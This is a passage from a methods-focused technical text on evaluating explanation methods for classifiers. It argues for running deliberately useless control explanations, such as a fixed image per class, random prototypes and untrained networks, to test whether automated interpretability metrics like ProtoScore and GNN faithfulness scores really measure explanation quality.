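Two of these projects compared automated scores with human results, but only for heat maps. In their 2021 study, Nguyen and colleagues used three scores for how well a heat map overlaps with a box drawn around the object. All three correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the network's labels. Heat maps from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier were about as useful on ImageNet as GradCAM's, with 72.1% accuracy against 72.6%.

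Kim and colleagues found near-zero correlation between similar scores and people's confidence in a prediction. This may be because the scores can stay high when the prediction is wrong. In their supplementary results, when the network misclassified a bird, the brightest point of the GradCAM heat map for the predicted species still fell on the bird 83% of the time. People can hardly use such a score to decide which predictions to reject. These scores measure plausibility, so the findings don't show whether a deletion test would do better.

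For prototypes, a rough comparison across papers is possible because five networks appear both in Davoodi and colleagues' table and in the one for Huang and colleagues' consistency score, which uses marked body parts. The rank correlation between consistency and the share of prototypes that people accepted is 0, and between consistency and the share of matches they accepted as similar it is 0.5. Five networks are far too few to settle anything, and the two papers used different encoders and datasets. But ProtoTree, which has the lowest consistency of the five, came second when people judged its prototypes, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

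In the neighbour experiments, people caught more than twice as many errors when shown five neighbours from different species as when shown five from the predicted species. Yet the display with different species does worse on the identical class test, because four of its five neighbours fail, while all five from the predicted species pass.

To check a metric directly, an evaluator could score the explanation for each of several hundred images and test whether people judge the model's output more accurately when the score is higher. The evaluator would test right and wrong outputs separately, because if higher-scoring explanations simply made people more trusting, the score would look helpful on right outputs and harmful on wrong ones.

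## Running control explanations and reporting the results

A control explanation is one the evaluator already knows is useless. If it scores about as well as the real explanation, the score is not evidence that the real one is good. A stock photograph can pass several of the tests for example-based explanations when each is used alone, so it is worth running one through all of them.

### One fixed image for each predicted class

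The control is a list of one correctly classified training image for each class. When the network predicts "tern", the program shows the tern image from the list, whatever the input looks like. The program uses nothing from the network except the predicted label.

Suppose an evaluator tries this on the subclass test from Hanawa and colleagues, with ten original classes merged into two large classes, A and B, of five each. The test set has 50 correctly classified photographs from each original class. The control shows the same frog photograph for every input in A and the same truck photograph for every input in B. The example is invented, but its scores follow from the definitions.

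| Test | Fixed-image control |
|---|---|
| Identical class | 100% |
| Fidelity | 100% |
| Same example after noise, if the prediction holds | 100% |
| Different examples for different classes | Always |
| Sufficiency | Every input that gets the frog is in A |
| Identical subclass | 20% |
| Number of different examples within a class | 1 |

The frog's recorded and predicted labels are both A, which is enough for perfect results on the identical class test and fidelity. An evaluator could also give the control a high distance-based contrast score by choosing a frog and a truck that lie far apart in latent space. The frog is sufficient to identify the prediction, but it adds no information beyond the label A, because an input gets the frog only if the network has already put it in A.

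As with gradient cosine, the control can seem to depend on the model, because a network with random weights predicts the other class for some inputs. Using the original predicted label for both networks removes this effect.

### Tests that the fixed image fails

On the subclass test, the frog matches 50 photographs in A and the truck matches 50 in B, so the control scores 100 out of 500, or 20%. The 0.32 that last-layer cosine scored with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 is therefore only about 12 points better than a fixed image. When the original classes are equally common, the control's score is the number of large classes divided by the number of original ones, so it would still be 20% if A contained three original classes and B seven. When they are not equally common, the control can score higher. If 60% of the photographs in A show frogs, a fixed frog scores 60% there. Evaluators should therefore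 calculate the control's score on their own data.

Counting the examples shown within each class also identifies the control. If pᵢ is the share of a class's inputs that get example i, then the effective number of examples is 1/Σpᵢ². Three examples with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 2.6, while the control gives 1 because it shows only one example per class. A high number is not enough by itself, because a program that showed a random image of the predicted class would also score high. That program would fail a stability test, since it would probably show a different image for a noisy copy of the input.

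Evaluators can also measure whether the examples resemble the input. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) defines relevance as the average similarity between an input and the examples shown for it, from 0 to 1. A control that always shows the same frog will be a poor match for most cats. But a raw-pixel search could score very well on relevance without using the model, so evaluators need to run that search as a control too.

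Participants in a user study soon learn which label goes with a fixed image, even without the caption "tern", because the same photograph always goes with the same answer. They should therefore predict the network's output on new inputs that come without explanations, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test. Beforehand, one group studies the real explanations and another studies the fixed images. The second group may well improve a little, because one picture per class teaches people something about the classes. The first group has to improve more than that, which is a harder test than comparing real explanations with none.

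### Published explanations that only encode the label

The closest published equivalent is in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026). They study networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In these networks, an extractor selects part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from that part.

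In their simplest example, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, so these two nodes can't distinguish the classes. The extractor can compare the red and blue counts, then select the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier only has to check the selected node's colour. The network is always right, but for a positive graph the user sees a violet node that has nothing to do with why the graph is positive. Unlike the frog, the violet node takes part in the computation, so a causal role in the decision does not make an explanation informative either.

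Azzolin and colleagues trained three network designs to behave this way by adding a penalty that pushed the extractor towards chosen nodes, which were background pixels for handwritten digits and punctuation marks for film reviews. Accuracy never fell by more than 2 points. They then checked how many of these explanations various faithfulness metrics rejected. The table gives the rejection rates for one design, GSAT.

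| Change the metric makes | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything outside the explanation | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Remove the explanation | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Swap everything outside it with another graph's | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Several kinds of change outside it (their new metric) | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The swapping metric rejects almost all useless explanations for molecules but almost none for film reviews. A metric that passed its checks on one dataset may be worthless on another, so the evaluator has to repeat the control on each dataset.

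Retraining the network also helps, because the green and violet nodes could swap roles without changing any prediction. Two equally accurate networks could therefore give opposite explanations of the same graph.

Research on text classifiers has found the same problem. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that methods trained to select important features can encode the prediction in their selection, and proposed the EVAL-X metric to detect this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) then found two simple ways to encode the label that get the best possible EVAL-X score. According to *Don't be fooled* (2023), metrics that train a new model on masked inputs have a related weakness, because the new model can learn the label from the positions of the masked features.

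### Random prototypes

To test whether a score depends on what the prototypes learned, the evaluator can replace each prototype with a random patch vector from a training image of the same class, then retrain only the last layer. If the score hardly changes, it does not depend on prototype learning. A quicker version keeps the network unchanged and displays k random prototypes instead of the k most activated, which tests only how the displayed prototypes are selected. *CoSy* (2024), a method for scoring written descriptions of neurons, applied the same principle to 50 neurons. Correct descriptions consistently scored high and random ones low, as they should with a sound metric.

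In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) ran a random control on prototype networks for graphs, comparing each explanation with a random part of the graph of the same size. One of their scores, unfaithfulness, is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL measures how much the class probabilities change when the network is given only the explanation. The best possible value is 0. The network ProtGNN scored 0.00 on a set of molecules, but random parts of the molecules also scored 0.00.

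Another score is the share of graphs on which the network's answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the network receives only the explanation.

| Network and data | Own explanation | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN, molecules | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| PIGNN+T, synthetic graphs | 0.21 | 0.57 |

ProtGNN scores 0.08 higher than PIGNN+T on the molecule dataset, but that difference amounts to one or two molecules per run, because the dataset has 188 graphs and each test set contains a tenth of them. The evidence for PIGNN+T is stronger because its explanations do far better than random ones.

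The random control has to run on the same model as the real explanation. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that recognises when a text classifier is receiving masked text and then outputs whatever confidence gives the best score. On ordinary text, the predictions and explanations stay the same. For film reviews, the sum of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores rose from 0.37 to 0.82 for the best of three explanation methods. Random words inside the wrapper scored 0.77, more than twice as much as any real method outside it. Compared with random words on the same wrapped model, the best method's lead is only 0.05. (The published figures for random words are identical for two datasets, which may be a copying error.)

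### An untrained network and a rescaled latent space

The evaluator can also calculate every score for a network of the same design with random weights. This shows whether a network that has learned nothing gets a good score, which can happen if it gives every input the same class and nearest prototype. The model randomisation test instead compares two rankings of the training cases. If the encoder was pretrained on other images, random weights are too easy to beat, so a fairer control is the pretrained encoder before any training on the new task.

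A different kind of control multiplies all latent vectors and prototypes by 10 and adjusts the later layers to compensate. The explanation stays the same, so any score that changes depends on the arbitrary scale of the latent space. ProtoScore's scores for continuity, contrast, consistency and confidence all change under this control.

### How an average hides a failure

Combining several scores into a total can undo the benefit of having them. Here are two invented methods.

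| Method | Correctness | Stability | Contrast | Compactness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.798 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.785 |

Method A ranks first, although its example belongs to the wrong class half the time. It could be a program that shows the same prototype for every input. If the network has two classes and predicts each equally often, such a program has a fidelity of 0.50 and perfect stability. The model could also store three more prototypes that users never see, far enough away to give a contrast of 0.90.

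The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. A ranks above B only if the weight on correctness is less than about 1.11 times the weight on each of the other scores.

ProtoScore, the toolkit from Monke and colleagues, averages nine scores with equal weights. One of them is compactness,

CP = exp(−0.08(M − 1)),

where M is the number of prototypes. One prototype scores 1.00, four score 0.79, and ten score 0.49. The formula is of little use for part-prototype networks, since 100 prototypes and 2,000 prototypes both score 0.00 after rounding. Every model that Monke and colleagues trained on the ECG200 heartbeats has four prototypes, so compactness adds the same 0.09 to every total and cannot separate them.

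The total also depends on the scale of the latent space. The least-trained MAP model on ECG200 has a total of 0.65. Shrinking its latent space tenfold would not change its predictions or examples. By the published formulas, however, it would raise consistency from 0.28 to 0.88 and confidence from 0.67 to 0.96, lower contrast from 0.43 to 0.04, and raise the total to 0.70, above all ten models in the comparison.

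Monke and colleagues warn that a high total score can hide poor correctness, and that the importance of each property depends on the application. They observe that continuity and contrast tend to rise together, because noise is less likely to push an input from one prototype to another when the prototypes are far apart. An equal-weight average therefore counts much the same thing twice.

Their results include a reversal like the one between A and B. The least-trained MSP model has a higher fidelity than the least-trained MAP model (1.00 against 0.69) but a lower total (0.59 against 0.65). Ranking them by fidelity alone would also be unreliable, because any model that labels every heartbeat normal would have a fidelity of 1.00 too. A control and a check on accuracy are more useful here than better weights.

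Monke and colleagues tested how ProtoScore responds to damaged data. When they added noise to 3% of the SAWSINE signals and rescored the original models, correctness, continuity and confidence each fell by up to 3 percentage points. The test is sensible, but it does not show that ProtoScore would give a useless explanation a low score.

### An order of work

The controls are most useful if the evaluator runs them before scoring the real explanation. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to keep only the scores that favour that explanation.

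1. Write down the claim, such as "these three images would be enough for the prediction". As Shanklin and colleagues argue, the evaluator must then justify the comparisons, what counts as a good result and the rule for combining results.
2. Fix the display, including the number of examples, any highlighted regions and any captions.
3. Check the classifier's accuracy for each class and compare its overall accuracy with the share of the largest class.
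4. Run the controls on the same model and inputs. Drop or repair any score on which a useless explanation does about as well as a good one should, or which changes when the latent space is rescaled.
5. Score the real explanation, keeping correct and wrong predictions separate.
6. Retrain the model several times and repeat the scoring.
7. If the claim is about users, test people on inputs that come without explanations.

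The report should state how many examples each explanation contains, because a result for 25 examples may not hold for one. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) evaluates explanations made up of 1, 5, 10 and 25 training examples, although the underlying methods rank the whole training set.

The table applies the reporting items to ProtoScore and to the Engram Memory Network (EMN), an image classifier that Kim and Ha introduced in *Engram Memory Network* (2026).

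| Item | What to report | ProtoScore | EMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | One sentence for each score | Nine named properties | Examples resemble the input, share its subclass and preserve information about it |
| Perturbation | Type, size and whether the prediction held | Noise at 5% of the value range, no filter | None |
| Examples shown | Number shown and number stored | Nearest of four on ECG200 | Three of 2,000 |
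| Correct and wrong predictions | Separate results | Not separated | Not separated |
| Training runs | Number of runs and spread | Retrained models for the consistency score | Means and standard deviations |
| Controls | Score of each control | Noise in 3% of one dataset | A chance level for subclasses |

EMN stores 2,000 randomly chosen training images as prototypes and uses them in classification. It compares an encoded input with all of them over 24 rounds, adjusting their activations each time, and shows the three most activated prototypes.

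EMN's best result is on a subclass test. Kim and Ha trained networks on 20 large classes, each made up of five hidden subclasses, and checked whether the top prototype came from the input's subclass. EMN scored 39.87%, and the next best network, ProtoPFormer, scored 19.49%. Kim and Ha give the chance level as 1%, which is right for an image drawn at random from all 100 subclasses. However, a control that always shows the same image for each large class would score up to 20%. ProtoPFormer does no better than this control, while EMN scores about twice as high, which supports Kim and Ha's conclusion that EMN chooses examples to suit the input and not just its class.

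It is less clear that EMN learned this from the task, because its encoder started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may already have separated many of the subclasses. A neighbour search with the pretrained encoder would show how much EMN's own training added.

One of the comparison networks, ProtoPFormer, seems to have accidentally become a fixed-image explainer. On HAM10000, a set of skin photographs, its accuracy was 66.95% with a standard deviation of 0.00. Kim and Ha also measured normalised mutual information, which indicates how much the prototypes reveal about the input, and ProtoPFormer scored 0.00 with no variation. A network that gave every photograph the same class and the same prototypes would produce these results. Visual similarity to the input, where lower scores are better, would not have revealed the problem on its own, because ProtoPFormer's score of 0.540 was close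 to ProtoPNet's 0.519.

EMN's mean accuracy also hides differences between datasets. Kim and Ha report that EMN has the highest mean accuracy over five datasets, at 87.62% against 87.54% for a network called ProtoViT. EMN is better than ProtoViT by 8.0 points on the skin photographs and 0.1 points on handwritten digits, but it is worse on the other three datasets, including by 5.4 points on birds.

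Averaging also affects how much of the decision the three displayed images cover. Training pushes the average entropy of the activations towards log 3, the value for three equally active prototypes. But the average is also log 3 when one input activates a single prototype and another activates nine equally. For the second input, the three images would leave out two thirds of the activation. Kim and Ha could report the share of activation that the three images cover for each input.

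They acknowledge relying on automated measures because a study with people was not feasible. The visual similarity measures they chose follow human judgements of resemblance, but people who agree that two skin photographs look alike may still be unable to tell when the diagnosis is wrong.
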